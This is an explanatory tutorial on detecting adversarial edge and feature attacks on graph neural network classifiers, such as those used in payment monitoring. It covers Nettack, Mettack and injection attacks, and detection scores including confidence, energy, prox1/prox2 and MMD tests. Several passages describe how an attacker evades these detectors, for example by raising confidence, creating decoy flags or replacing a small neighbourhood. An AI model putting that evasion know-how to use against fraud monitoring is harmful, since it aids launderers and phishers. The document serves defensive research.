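# Detecting adversarial perturbations in graph neural networks at inference time

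## How a few changed edges alter a node's prediction, and what a detector must decide

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Each node has a list of numbers called its features. In node classification, the model learns from a small number of nodes whose classes are already known, then assigns every node to one of a few classes. In transaction monitoring, for example, accounts are nodes and payments are edges, and the model labels each account ordinary or suspicious using both the account's own record and the accounts it trades with.

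Using the neighbours makes the model more accurate, but it also lets an outsider influence its predictions, because the holder of a suspicious account can choose whom to pay. Heijmans (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, describes a launderer who, without altering the model, redirects payments to different counterparties until the model labels the account benign. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the input that produces a wrong output.

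Most defences either clean the graph before the model receives it or make the model more robust. Detection leaves the model unchanged and flags predictions that someone may have manipulated. In *Detecting Topology Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2022) argue for detection because other defences usually reduce accuracy, while a detector does not interfere with the classifier. Acting on a false alarm, however, can still reduce accuracy.

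### From neighbours to a label

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the model that most of these attacks and detectors take as their test case. The two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN) computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W_0)\,W_1\big).$$

Here $X$ holds the features, one row per node, and $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the learned weights. The matrix $\hat{A}$ encodes the graph. It is built from the adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Adding 1s on the diagonal makes every node its own neighbour. Dividing the entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ by $\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$ then gives $\hat{A}$, where $\tilde{d}_i$ is the number of $i$'s neighbours, including $i$ itself. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each node's row with a weighted sum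 of its own row and its neighbours' rows. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The inputs to the softmax are the logits, one raw score per class for each node. The softmax exponentiates each node's logits and divides the results by their sum, which gives the probabilities in $Z$.

Because $\hat{A}$ appears twice, a node's prediction depends on everything within two steps of it. More generally, after $k$ rounds of aggregation, a node's representation includes information from its $k$-step neighbourhood (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*).

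Suppose account $v$ has traded with two accounts, $a$ and $b$. Each account has two features, a count of ordinary signs and a count of suspicious signs. Account $v$ has one of each, so its own record is neutral, while $a$ and $b$ each have one suspicious sign. Let $W_0$ be the identity matrix and $W_1$ three times the identity. No number is negative, so ReLU changes nothing. The holder of $v$ then pays two new accounts, $c$ and $d$, which each have two ordinary signs and no other trading partners.

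| | Before | After two added edges |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on $v$'s own features | 0.444 | 0.440 |
| Weight on each of $a$ and $b$ | 0.340 | 0.221 |
| Weight on each of $c$ and $d$ | none | 0.221 |
| Logit for "suspicious" | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Logit for "ordinary" | 1.33 | 3.98 |
| Probability of "suspicious" | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The label flips, although the weights and $v$'s own features are unchanged. The new edges added contrary evidence and also diluted the old evidence, because $v$ now has four neighbours and the normalisation shrinks the share of each. If $c$ and $d$ had each carried only one ordinary sign, the two logits would have tied.

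The margin of a class is the model's score for that class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means that the model has picked another class. In logits, the margin of "suspicious" went from 2.04 to −1.33. Some authors compute the margin from probabilities instead, which gives a change from 0.77 to −0.58.

Aggregation works well on graphs with homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a label or similar features. Xu and colleagues treat homophily as an assumption built into most GNNs, but Kipf and Welling note that edges need not encode similarity and may carry other information. This matters for detection because a node with dissimilar neighbours stands out only if connected nodes in the unperturbed graph are usually similar.

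### What the attacker can do

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, set out the threat model that later work mostly keeps. The attacker picks a victim node and looks for a changed graph that pushes the margin of the victim's original class as far below zero as possible. A budget caps the total changes to edges and feature entries. In their main experiments, the budget was the victim's number of neighbours plus two, because predictions for nodes with many neighbours are harder to change. "A few" changes could therefore mean four for the holder of $v$ above and 102 for the holder of an account with a hundred partners.

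An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the model's weights are fixed. A poisoning attack changes it before training, so the model learns its weights from the tampered graph. Inference-time detection most naturally concerns evasion, but the two attacks are harder to separate on graphs than on images, because in the usual benchmark set-up the unlabelled nodes are already in the graph during training. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven topics, Kipf and Welling trained with 20 labelled papers per class and the whole graph. Zügner and colleagues concluded that an attacker in this setting should expect the defender to retrain, and they reported most of their results for poisoning. Many detector papers followed them, so a detector that inspects predictions may have been tested only on models trained on tampered graphs. Poisoning also affects any detector that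 trains its own model, such as the one by Xu and colleagues.

A direct attack changes the victim's own edges or features. An attacker who can't do that can use an indirect attack (Zügner and colleagues call it an influencer attack), which changes only other nodes. This works because predictions depend on nodes two steps away, so a new payment between $a$ and a stranger also affects $v$. The indirect attack is weaker. On their version of Cora, a GCN classified 90% of the target nodes correctly on the clean graph, 67% after the indirect attack and 1% after the direct one, all with retraining. Adding edges from the target to random nodes of other classes left 61% correct, so much of the direct attack's effect comes from choosing the edges well.

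Most attacks change edges. Feature changes also work, but Zügner and colleagues found that they moved the margin less than edge changes did. Combining the two flipped a label after about three changes on average in the simplified model that their attack targets. In node injection, the attacker adds new nodes and chooses their features and links, without altering existing nodes or edges. *TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is often the realistic case. For example, an attacker can't change the references in a published paper but can publish a fake paper that cites it.

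Attackers also differ in what they know. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds. White-box attackers have the model's weights. Grey-box attackers have the training labels and use them to fit a substitute model. Black-box attackers have neither the weights nor the labels and can at most query the model for its outputs.

### The attacks that detectors face in tests

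Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018, is usually the first attack used to test a detector. It replaces the GCN with a linear approximation, $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2 X W)$, and calculates how much each permitted edge or feature change would shift the victim node's margin. It then makes the most effective change and repeats until the budget runs out. To keep the changes inconspicuous, Nettack requires the graph's degree distribution to stay statistically close to the original and adds a feature only if it plausibly occurs alongside the node's existing features.

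The fast gradient attack (FGA) is a white-box method. It computes the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to every possible edge, adds or removes the edge between the pair of nodes with the largest absolute gradient, and repeats. Gradients only roughly predict the effect of such a change because an edge can only be present or absent. When Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with the actual change in loss, sometimes even the sign was wrong.

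To lower accuracy across the whole graph, DICE deletes random edges between nodes of the same class and adds random edges between nodes of different classes, without any optimisation. Zhang, Khan and Coates (2019), in *Comparing and Detecting Adversarial Attacks for Graph Deep Learning*, applied a similar method to single nodes, using half the budget for random deletions and half for links to nodes with different labels. This reduced GCN accuracy on the targets from about 87% to about 50%, while Nettack reduced it to about 16%.

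Mettack, also called Meta Attack, is a poisoning attack on overall accuracy. According to *DeepInsight* (2021), the attack treats the input graph as a hyperparameter of training. It then differentiates through the training process to find the edges whose change would most damage the resulting model.

Graph injection attacks add new nodes to a graph. In the KDD-CUP 2020 competition, entrants could add at most 500 nodes to a citation network of more than 600,000. They had no access to the target model and could add nodes only after it had been trained. The best entry lowered the accuracy of the target models by 3.7%. Zou and colleagues later achieved a reduction of 8.08% with TDGIA, which first picks the existing nodes that are most useful to attach to and then optimises the injected nodes' features.

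Many of these attacks connect the target to nodes with different features and labels, which helps the defender. *DeepInsight* reports this pattern from earlier work, and the payments to $c$ and $d$ in the example fit it. Nettack's filters do little to hide it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their simple detector worked because the filters constrain the graph as a whole but still allow the target's immediate surroundings to look unusual. None of the five attacks was designed to evade a detector that inspects those surroundings, and attackers who know the detector are harder to detect.

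### Detection as a test on the observed graph

The defender has only the observed graph, with no clean copy to compare it with. *Node Copying for Protection Against Graph Neural Network Topology Attacks* (2020), which tries to repair predictions after an attack, also states that only the attacked graph is available. If the defender had the clean graph, subtracting one adjacency matrix from the other would show every changed edge. An old snapshot is a poor substitute in a live payment network because most of the differences would be ordinary new payments.

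The defender runs a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis for node $v$ is that nobody manipulated the part of the graph on which $v$'s prediction depends. The detector computes a score $s(v)$ from the observed graph and the model, and flags the prediction if $s(v)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Zhang and colleagues used a score that measures how much neighbouring predictions disagree. They fitted a normal curve to the logarithm of the score on unperturbed nodes, then set $\tau$ so that the curve's upper tail equalled the false-alarm rate they would accept. The calculation uses only unattacked nodes because the scores of attacked nodes depend on an attack the defender hasn't seen yet. A flag therefore means that the score would be rare for an unattacked node, which is different from the probability that this node was attacked.

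A detector can look for victim nodes, altered edges, or injected nodes. In the example, a victim detector should flag $v$, and an edge detector should flag the payments from $v$ to $c$ and from $v$ to $d$. If $c$ and $d$ were fake accounts opened for the attack, an injected-node detector should flag them but not $v$. One kind of output can be converted into another. Xu and colleagues took a method that rates edges by the similarity of their endpoints and averaged the ratings of each node's edges to get a node score. This conversion is unreliable when the attack is indirect, because the altered edges then do not touch the victim.

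Attacks on the whole graph need a different definition of "victim", since the attacker wants to change as many predictions as possible. For these attacks, Xu and colleagues count a node as a victim if the attack altered its neighbourhood, whether or not its label changed. Scores against Nettack therefore measure something somewhat different from scores against DICE or Mettack, even when they appear in the same table.

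Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. Take an invented test with 40 attacked and 2,000 unattacked nodes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked nodes | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Unattacked nodes | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR, or recall) is the share of attacked nodes that the detector flags, here 32/40 = 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unattacked nodes that it flags, here 200/2,000 = 10%. Lowering the threshold raises both. These rates are invented but close to real ones. Zhang and colleagues kept the FPR below 15% and report a TPR against Nettack of 79.5% on Cora, 88.5% on the citation network Citeseer and 77.5% on Polblogs, a network of political blogs.

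AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked node scores higher than a randomly chosen unattacked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table above gives 80,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the attacked node scores higher in 72,000 of them, counting each tie as half. AUROC is useful for comparing scores, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use, including ones that flag half the graph. It also varies widely with the attack. On Cora, the better variant of the detector by Xu and colleagues reached 0.94 against direct Nettack and 0.66 against the indirect version.

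An unattacked node can still be misclassified. On the clean graph, the GCN that Zügner and colleagues tested correctly classified 82.3% of the nodes with six to ten neighbours, so more than one in six were wrong before any attack. For example, a statistics paper that mostly cites biology papers has neighbours mainly from another class and a small or negative classification margin, and most detection scores for it are much like those for a node after Nettack. But nobody manipulated it, so the null hypothesis is true and a flag counts as a false positive. Conversely, if an attack fails to change a node's label, the node still counts as attacked and the detector should flag it.

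Finding the model's errors is useful, but a wrong label on an untouched node is a reason to improve the model, whereas a manipulated node is a reason to investigate whoever made the edges. Confusing the two can also make an experiment misleading. The Nettack protocol chooses targets that the model classified correctly, and nearly all of them end up misclassified. If the unattacked comparison nodes are all correctly classified too, a score that merely predicts mistakes will separate the two groups almost perfectly without detecting anything specific to an attack. A fair test has to include unattacked nodes that the model misclassifies, in about the same proportion as on the clean graph.

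## Scores computed from the model's outputs

The detection scores that need the least computation use only the classifier's logits for each node and the class probabilities that the softmax computes from them, so the defender doesn't have to train a second model. Some of these scores use one node's output alone, while others compare it with the outputs of the node's neighbours. The comparison matters because a good attack can leave the attacked node's own output looking normal.

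### Confidence, entropy, margin and energy

Let $z_1, \dots, z_C$ be a node's logits for the $C$ classes and $p_1, \dots, p_C$ the probabilities that softmax computes from them. *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning* (2025) defines a node's confidence as its maximum probability, $\max_c p_c$. Subtracting this from 1 gives a detection score that is high when confidence is low. Entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to $\log C$, when all classes are equally likely.

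The margin of the predicted class is its lead over the runner-up, and a small margin counts as suspicious. Attack papers usually report a different margin. *Bayesian graph convolutional neural networks for semi-supervised classification* (2018), for example, computes it for the true class. A defender doesn't know the true class at inference time, so they can use only the margin of the predicted class, which is never negative.

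With two classes, confidence, margin and entropy rank nodes identically, because each depends only on the gap between the two logits. With more classes, they can disagree. For example, the outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence, but the first is more uncertain by margin (0 versus 0.25) and less uncertain by entropy (0.69 versus 1.04).

Energy is minus the log of the summed exponentiated logits:

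$$E = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{z_c}.$$

The energy score reflects the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is close to minus that logit. High energy therefore means that no class has much support, and defenders treat it as suspicious.

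The next table lists all four scores for account $v$ from the payment example, before the attack, after the payments to $c$ and $d$, and after a third payment to another account with two ordinary signs.

| | Before | Two added edges | Three added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | suspicious | ordinary | ordinary |
| Confidence | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Entropy | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Margin of the predicted label (logits) | 2.04 | 1.33 | 2.31 |
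| Energy | −3.50 | −4.21 | −4.89 |

After two payments, the model is slightly less confident in its prediction than before, and a strict threshold might catch the attack. After three, it is more confident in the wrong label than it ever was in the right one. The energy score fails sooner because the new partners' strong features raise the winning logit. Energy drops with the first two payments, so the attacked account already looks more normal than the untouched one.

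As in the toy example, Nettack pushes the margin of the victim's original class as far below zero as the budget permits. Once the label has flipped, a more negative margin means a larger lead for the wrong class. Every change the attacker makes after the flip therefore increases the model's confidence in the error, so an attacker with budget left has no reason to stop while the model is still uncertain.

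Measured margins fit the expectation that low confidence is a better sign of a clumsy attack than of a good one. Zhang, Khan and Coates report that, across their 40 target nodes on Cora, the GCN's average margin for the true class was 0.506 on the clean graph, 0.153 after random edge changes and −0.459 after Nettack. After Nettack, the wrong class led on average by nearly as much as the true class had on the clean graph, while the random changes left the average much closer to zero. These figures need some caution, because an average near zero can also come from a mixture of confident right and confident wrong answers, and the paper prints the same Nettack margins for Citeseer as for Cora, to three decimals, which looks like a copying error.

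Calibration doesn't solve the problem. When a calibrated model makes predictions with confidence 0.8, for example, 80% of them are right, but this is an average over ordinary data. It need not hold for nodes whose neighbours an attacker has chosen. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked calibration directly in *The Confidence Trap*. They took a trained and calibrated GCN, changed only edges attached to the target node, and required the predicted label to stay the same. They assumed white-box access, which is generous to the attacker.

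The attack can drive the model's confidence towards 1. Dang and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who connects to highly trusted accounts until the model is certain that the fraudster is legitimate. The attack can also lower confidence by spreading the probability towards an even split. Random edge flips around the target lowered confidence about two thirds as much as the optimised attack did. Of the nine calibration methods they tested against the confidence-lowering attack, DCGC, which reweights the graph's edges, had the smallest calibration error on all eight datasets.

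An attacker can hide a victim node from a confidence-based detector by raising the model's confidence in its prediction for that node. An attacker could also lower the model's confidence on unimportant accounts, producing decoy flags that a human must check and making the important flag harder to find. These decoys would technically be true positives, since someone did manipulate the nodes' edges.

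These scores are useful for finding ordinary mistakes. In *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. They measure it by the negative of the highest expected class probability, and treat a high value as a sign that the predicted class is likely to be wrong. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of evidence. They measure it as $C/(e + C)$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $e$ is the total evidence for all of them, so with two classes it falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as the evidence rises from 2 to 18. Neither quantity corresponds well to manipulation, because a node attacked by Nettack may have plenty of evidence for the wrong class from real neighbours with familiar features.

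Another approach is to monitor average confidence across the whole graph. *Graph Posterior Network* (2021) replaced increasing fractions of the edges, at random or with the DICE attack, and tracked average confidence alongside accuracy. A shift in average confidence could indicate a large global attack, but it could not identify which node was targeted. An attack on one node in a graph of thousands would barely change the average.

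### Averaging energy over neighbours

If the victim's own energy is uninformative, one might hope to learn more from the energy around it. GNNSafe, from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, does use the neighbours' energy, though for another purpose. It looks for out-of-distribution nodes, meaning nodes from a different source than the training data, such as papers from later years. Wu and colleagues show that ordinary training tends to push down the energy of nodes like those in the training set, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar node. GNNSafe then smooths the energies over the graph:

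$$E_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha E_i + \frac{1-\alpha}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} E_j.$$

Here $E_i$ is the energy of node $i$, $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the node's own energy. With their default $\alpha = 0.5$, each round replaces a node's energy with the midpoint between that energy and its neighbours' average. They run two rounds and flag a node if the result exceeds a threshold.

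The AUROCs below are for telling unfamiliar nodes from familiar ones, with a GCN and no unfamiliar nodes in training.

| Source of the unfamiliar nodes | Confidence | Energy | GNNSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, randomly generated graph | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Cora, interpolated features | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Cora, classes left out of training | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Twitch, other subgraphs | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
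| Arxiv, papers after 2017 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Smoothing helped in every row, and *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) still describes GNNSafe as the state of the art for out-of-distribution detection on single nodes. The results are less encouraging in the harder rows, such as Arxiv, where a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the later papers also flagged 87% of the earlier ones.

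None of this is evidence about attacks. Despite its name, the "structure manipulation" test in the first row didn't involve one. Wu and colleagues generated an entire graph at random and treated all its nodes as unfamiliar. An unfamiliar node in that test has only unfamiliar neighbours, so averaging pools many measurements of the same thing. The victim of a targeted attack usually has neighbours that nobody attacked. If its energy were unusually high, averaging would pull it towards theirs, as Wu and colleagues' own analysis of the update implies. With two rounds of smoothing, the energy of $v$ in the payment example still moves in the wrong direction, from −3.21 before the attack to −3.63 after the payments to $c$ and $d$.

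### Measuring disagreement: prox1 and prox2

Averaging the neighbours' outputs removes the differences that a targeted attack creates between them. The original neighbours still support the node's original label, while those the attack adds support another. Zhang, Khan and Coates built two scores from these differences, using an idea from node embedding methods, which represent nodes as points in space and place related nodes close together. In these methods, first-order proximity is the similarity of two nodes that share an edge, and second-order proximity is the similarity of two nodes that share a neighbour. Zhang et al. treat the classifier's output as a kind of embedding and expect Nettack to disturb both similarities.

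To compare two outputs they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

which is 0 when the outputs are equal and grows as $q$ gives less probability to the classes that $p$ favours. Write $p_i$ for node $i$'s vector of softmax probabilities. Then

$$\mathrm{prox1}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} D(p_i \,\|\, p_j),$$

$$\mathrm{prox2}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|\,(|N(i)|-1)}\sum_{j \in N(i)}\;\sum_{k \in N(i),\,k\neq j} D(p_j \,\|\, p_k).$$

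The score prox1 is the mean divergence between the node's output and each neighbour's, and prox2 is the mean divergence over ordered pairs of neighbours. The pairs are ordered because the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ generally differs from the divergence from $q$ to $p$.

Suppose a node has two neighbours that both output (0.9, 0.1). They agree, so prox2 is 0. The attacker adds two neighbours that output (0.1, 0.9). Four neighbours make 12 ordered pairs. In four of them the two outputs are equal and contribute nothing. In the other eight the divergence is

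$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.8\log 9 \approx 1.76,$$

and prox2 is $8 \times 1.76 / 12 \approx 1.17$. If the victim's own output becomes (0.4, 0.6), its divergence is 0.75 from each old neighbour and 0.31 from each new one, so prox1 is about 0.53. If the attack works better and the victim outputs (0.1, 0.9), prox1 rises to 0.88. A confidence score would move the other way, since the model has gone from 60% to 90% sure.

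The payment example holds the neighbours' outputs fixed, but in a real GCN they change, because $a$ and $b$ take in information from $v$ and, through $v$, from $c$ and $d$. After the two payments, the probability of "suspicious" for $a$ and $b$ falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the contrast between old and new partners shrinks. The prox2 for $v$ rises from 0 to 0.32. With the third payment it is 0.24, still well above zero when confidence has become useless. Xu and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, arguing that aggregation smooths the outputs, so measuring disagreement on them directly loses some of the signal.

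### How well the two scores detect attacks

Zhang, Khan and Coates tested victim detection on a GCN by using Nettack to attack 40 target nodes in each of three datasets, changing only edges. They describe Nettack in its poisoning form, in which the attacker's surrogate model trains on the changed graph. They flagged a node if either prox1 or prox2 exceeded its own threshold, which they set from scores on unperturbed nodes. This experiment produced the recall figures given earlier (79.5% on Cora, 88.5% on Citeseer and 77.5% on Polblogs, with false alarms below 15%). Prox2 did better than prox1.

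Prox2 probably does better because it ignores the victim's own output. That output blends the two camps, so it is never very far from either, while the camps are further from each other. Ignoring the victim's output also means that prox2 can rise even when the attack fails to flip the label, which suits the definition of a victim as a manipulated node.

The three recall figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. Each corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 200, which is consistent with 40 targets attacked in five runs each, and repeated runs on the same target add little information. With 40 separate targets, a recall near 80% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the gap between Citeseer and the other two datasets could be due to chance.

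Against Mettack, a global attack, the scores were much weaker. The AUROC was 0.65 for prox1 and 0.72 for prox2 on Cora, and 0.61 and 0.73 on Citeseer. The arithmetic of prox2 suggests why. Keep the same two outputs as in the worked example, and let the node have $n$ old neighbours and $m$ new ones. Then

$$\mathrm{prox2} = \frac{2nm}{(n+m)(n+m-1)} \times 1.76.$$

This score stays above 0.88 when a targeted attack doubles a node's number of neighbours, however many it had. A global attack spreads its edits over many nodes, so each node may gain only one neighbour. If the node already had nine, the score is only 0.35. Many unattacked nodes can score similarly because they also have one neighbour that disagrees with the rest.

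Xu and colleagues later retested the KL-based score under more attacks, along with its 2021 successor, a single-node test based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The ranges below are AUROCs across Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed for detecting victims of poisoning when the model is a GCN. IG-JSMA is another targeted attack.

| Attack | KL score (2019) | Single-node test (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack, direct | 0.76–0.83 | 0.82–0.90 |
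| FGA | 0.75–0.84 | 0.85–0.91 |
| IG-JSMA | 0.76–0.86 | 0.77–0.83 |
| DICE | 0.54–0.64 | 0.67–0.70 |
| Mettack | 0.55–0.73 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Nettack, indirect | 0.55–0.64 | 0.62–0.68 |

The 2019 score did worse in the retest than in the original experiment. Its original recall of 79.5% at a 15% false-alarm rate would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.91 if attacked and unattacked scores both followed normal curves with the same spread. Xu and colleagues got 0.81 on Cora. Their attacker could make two fewer changes per victim than Nettack's usual budget allows, which leaves less to detect. They also ran the older methods at default settings, as baselines for their own detector, DETECTA, and baselines seldom get the most careful tuning. The true AUROC for direct Nettack probably lies between 0.81 and 0.91.

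Both experiments used a GCN, which Zhang, Khan and Coates chose partly because Nettack damages it most. They also attacked a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each edge. After Nettack, the GAT still classified 45% of the Cora targets correctly, compared with 16% for the GCN, and its average margin was close to zero. They didn't test detection on the GAT. A model that gives the attacker's edges less weight produces different outputs around the victim, so a threshold that works for a GCN may not work for that model.

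### Testing a set of nodes at once

*Detection and Defense of Topological Adversarial Attacks on Graphs* (Zhang, Regol and colleagues, 2021) proposes two tests. The first is a threshold test for a single node, aimed at targeted attacks. The second tests whether a given subset of nodes has been corrupted. Testing nodes as a group can help because weak evidence about each one can add up to strong evidence about the group.

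The single-node test is in the right-hand column of the table above. For a group of outputs, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is, in its standard form, the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies. For the four neighbours in the worked example, the average output is (0.5, 0.5), with entropy 0.69, each separate output has entropy 0.33, and the divergence is 0.37. The main practical difference from the KL divergence is that the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed the log of the number of classes, while the KL divergence has no upper limit. An output of (0.5, 0.5) has a KL divergence of 3.9 from one of (0.0001, 0.9999), so a single very confident neighbour can dominate prox1 or prox2 at an unperturbed node. This may partly explain why the later test did better in most of the comparisons, although the older score was ahead on three of the four datasets under IG-JSMA.

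The test for a set is a kernel two-sample test. A two-sample test compares two collections of data and asks whether one distribution could have produced both. Xu and colleagues describe this one as based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel $k(x, y)$, a function that measures how similar two items are. A Gaussian kernel, for instance, is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If $x$ and $x'$ are drawn from the first collection, and $y$ and $y'$ from the second, then

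$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each collection, and the last is the similarity between them. If both collections come from the same distribution, the terms cancel. A common way to judge whether an observed value is large is to pool the two collections, split the pool at random many times, and count how often a split gives a value at least as large. With too few nodes, this test cannot produce a small p-value. Two suspect and two reference nodes allow only six splits, and swapping the two halves doesn't change the value, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/3. With five of each, there are 252 splits and the smallest possible p-value is below 0.01.

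Pooling scores across nodes can make an attack much easier to detect. If a score has an AUROC of 0.70, about what prox2 achieves against Mettack, attacked nodes score on average 0.74 standard deviations higher than unattacked ones under the normal curves assumed earlier. That difference is too small to identify any one node as attacked, but the average over 25 attacked nodes would lie 3.7 standard errors above the average for unattacked ones. This assumes that the 25 scores are independent and that all 25 nodes were attacked. If only five were, the shift falls to 0.7 standard errors, which is too small to detect reliably. Whoever runs the test therefore has to choose beforehand a set likely to contain a high proportion of attacked nodes, such as the accounts that one intermediary opened. A positive result still doesn't show which members of the set to investigate.

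The independence assumption is more of a problem, because neighbouring nodes share neighbours and so their outputs are correlated. A test that ignores this will find significance too easily. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) examines why MMD tests had failed to separate natural from adversarial data in earlier work, and identifies three causes. The first is dependence within the adversarial data, which the paper handles with the wild bootstrap, a resampling method that allows for dependence. The second is that a Gaussian kernel captures too little of the data's structure, so the paper uses a kernel learned by a neural network. The third is that the test had not been tuned for power, its chance of detecting a real difference. The paper doesn't concern graphs, but all three problems plausibly arise there too.

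Zhang, Regol and colleagues also applied their detection method to a real Bitcoin transaction network to illustrate its potential practical benefit. Testing sets of accounts makes sense in a payment network because a launderer rarely uses only one. But connected accounts in such a network often have different labels, which causes problems for every score based on disagreement.

### Few neighbours, mixed neighbourhoods and indirect attacks

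A score that averages over neighbours is noisy when a node has few of them, and prox2 is undefined for a node with only one, because there are no pairs of neighbours to compare. Many nodes in the benchmark graphs have few neighbours. The average is about 4.0 on Cora and 3.5 on Citeseer, calculated from the node and edge counts that Xu and colleagues give. If a node has three neighbours, one unusual but legitimate citation affects four of the six ordered pairs.

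A small neighbourhood is also easy to replace entirely. The scores detect a conflict between old and new neighbours, and in the formula for prox2 this conflict vanishes when $n = 0$. An attacker whose budget is the number of neighbours plus two can always delete every old edge and add two new ones. The new neighbours then agree with each other and with the victim, so both scores are close to zero. The launderer in the running example can't do this because past payments can't be deleted, but a social network user can unfollow people. Deleting every old edge would be conspicuous on other grounds if the node had a hundred neighbours, but not if it had two.

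This approach assumes homophily, meaning that connected nodes tend to have the same label. An untouched paper with two neighbours that output (0.9, 0.1) and two that output (0.1, 0.9) has a prox2 of 1.17, the same as the attacked node in the worked example, so no threshold can separate the two. The defender can accept such nodes as false alarms where they are rare, but in some graphs they are typical. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) uses an Ethereum transaction graph of 153,477 wallets, 1,127 of them labelled as phishing. The labels in this graph are anti-homophilic, meaning that connected wallets tend to have different labels.

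In such a graph, the model might correctly classify a phishing wallet, with output (0.1, 0.9), and output (0.9, 0.1) for every wallet the phisher has taken money from. Nobody has altered the graph, yet prox1 is 1.76, twice the value for the most successful attack in the worked example. If the owner then adds payments from other phishing wallets, prox1 falls, so for exactly the nodes the defender cares about, the score goes down under attack when it should go up. prox2 works better here, because the neighbours' outputs agree until the owner adds those payments, but it would fail wherever an honest account deals with both phishing and legitimate wallets.

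Entropy has related problems. *Diagnosing GNN Failure Modes with Layer-Wise Probe Entropy* (2026) measured the entropy of class predictions at every layer of a GNN and checked, node by node, whether entropy rises when the probability of the true class falls. It recommends validating entropy on graphs with low homophily before using it for individual nodes. Work on adapting uncertainty scores to such graphs includes *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory* (2025), which compares several estimators, including energy-based ones, across GNN designs. But it compares them on out-of-distribution nodes, and an estimator that detects unfamiliar nodes may still miss a victim node surrounded by familiar ones.

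Indirect attacks also weaken the scores, because the victim's list of neighbours stays the same and the only visible effect at the victim is a shift in some neighbours' outputs. If the victim has ten neighbours and the attacker works through one, nine of the ten terms in prox1 compare the victim with neighbours whose edges the attacker did not change. The neighbour that the attacker used now has unusual edges and may exceed the threshold instead of the victim, which would send an investigator to the wrong account. In the retest by Xu and colleagues, the 2019 score reached an AUROC of 0.64 against indirect Nettack on Cora and 0.55, barely better than chance, on Cora-ML and Pubmed. A defender therefore misses more of these attacks, but each does less harm on average because the indirect attack flips far fewer labels.

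## Scores computed from the neighbourhood and the edges

The scores prox1 and prox2 compare class probabilities that the GNN has already blended across neighbours. A defender who has the graph can examine what each neighbour contributes before it is blended, or can delete edges and rerun the model. In the payment example, deleting edges reveals the conflict around account $v$. The table gives the model's probability for "suspicious".

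| Edges removed from $v$ | Before the attack | After the payments to $c$ and $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| The edge to $a$ (or to $b$) | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| The edge to $c$ (or to $d$) | no such edge | 0.50 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Before the attack, both edges support the same label, and deleting one weakens that support slightly. After the attack, deleting an old edge pushes $v$ further towards "ordinary", while deleting a new one brings it back to an even split. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Graph Data*, measured edge importance this way, deleting one edge at a time and recording the change in the prediction. Deleting most of the edges around their example target hardly changed the prediction.

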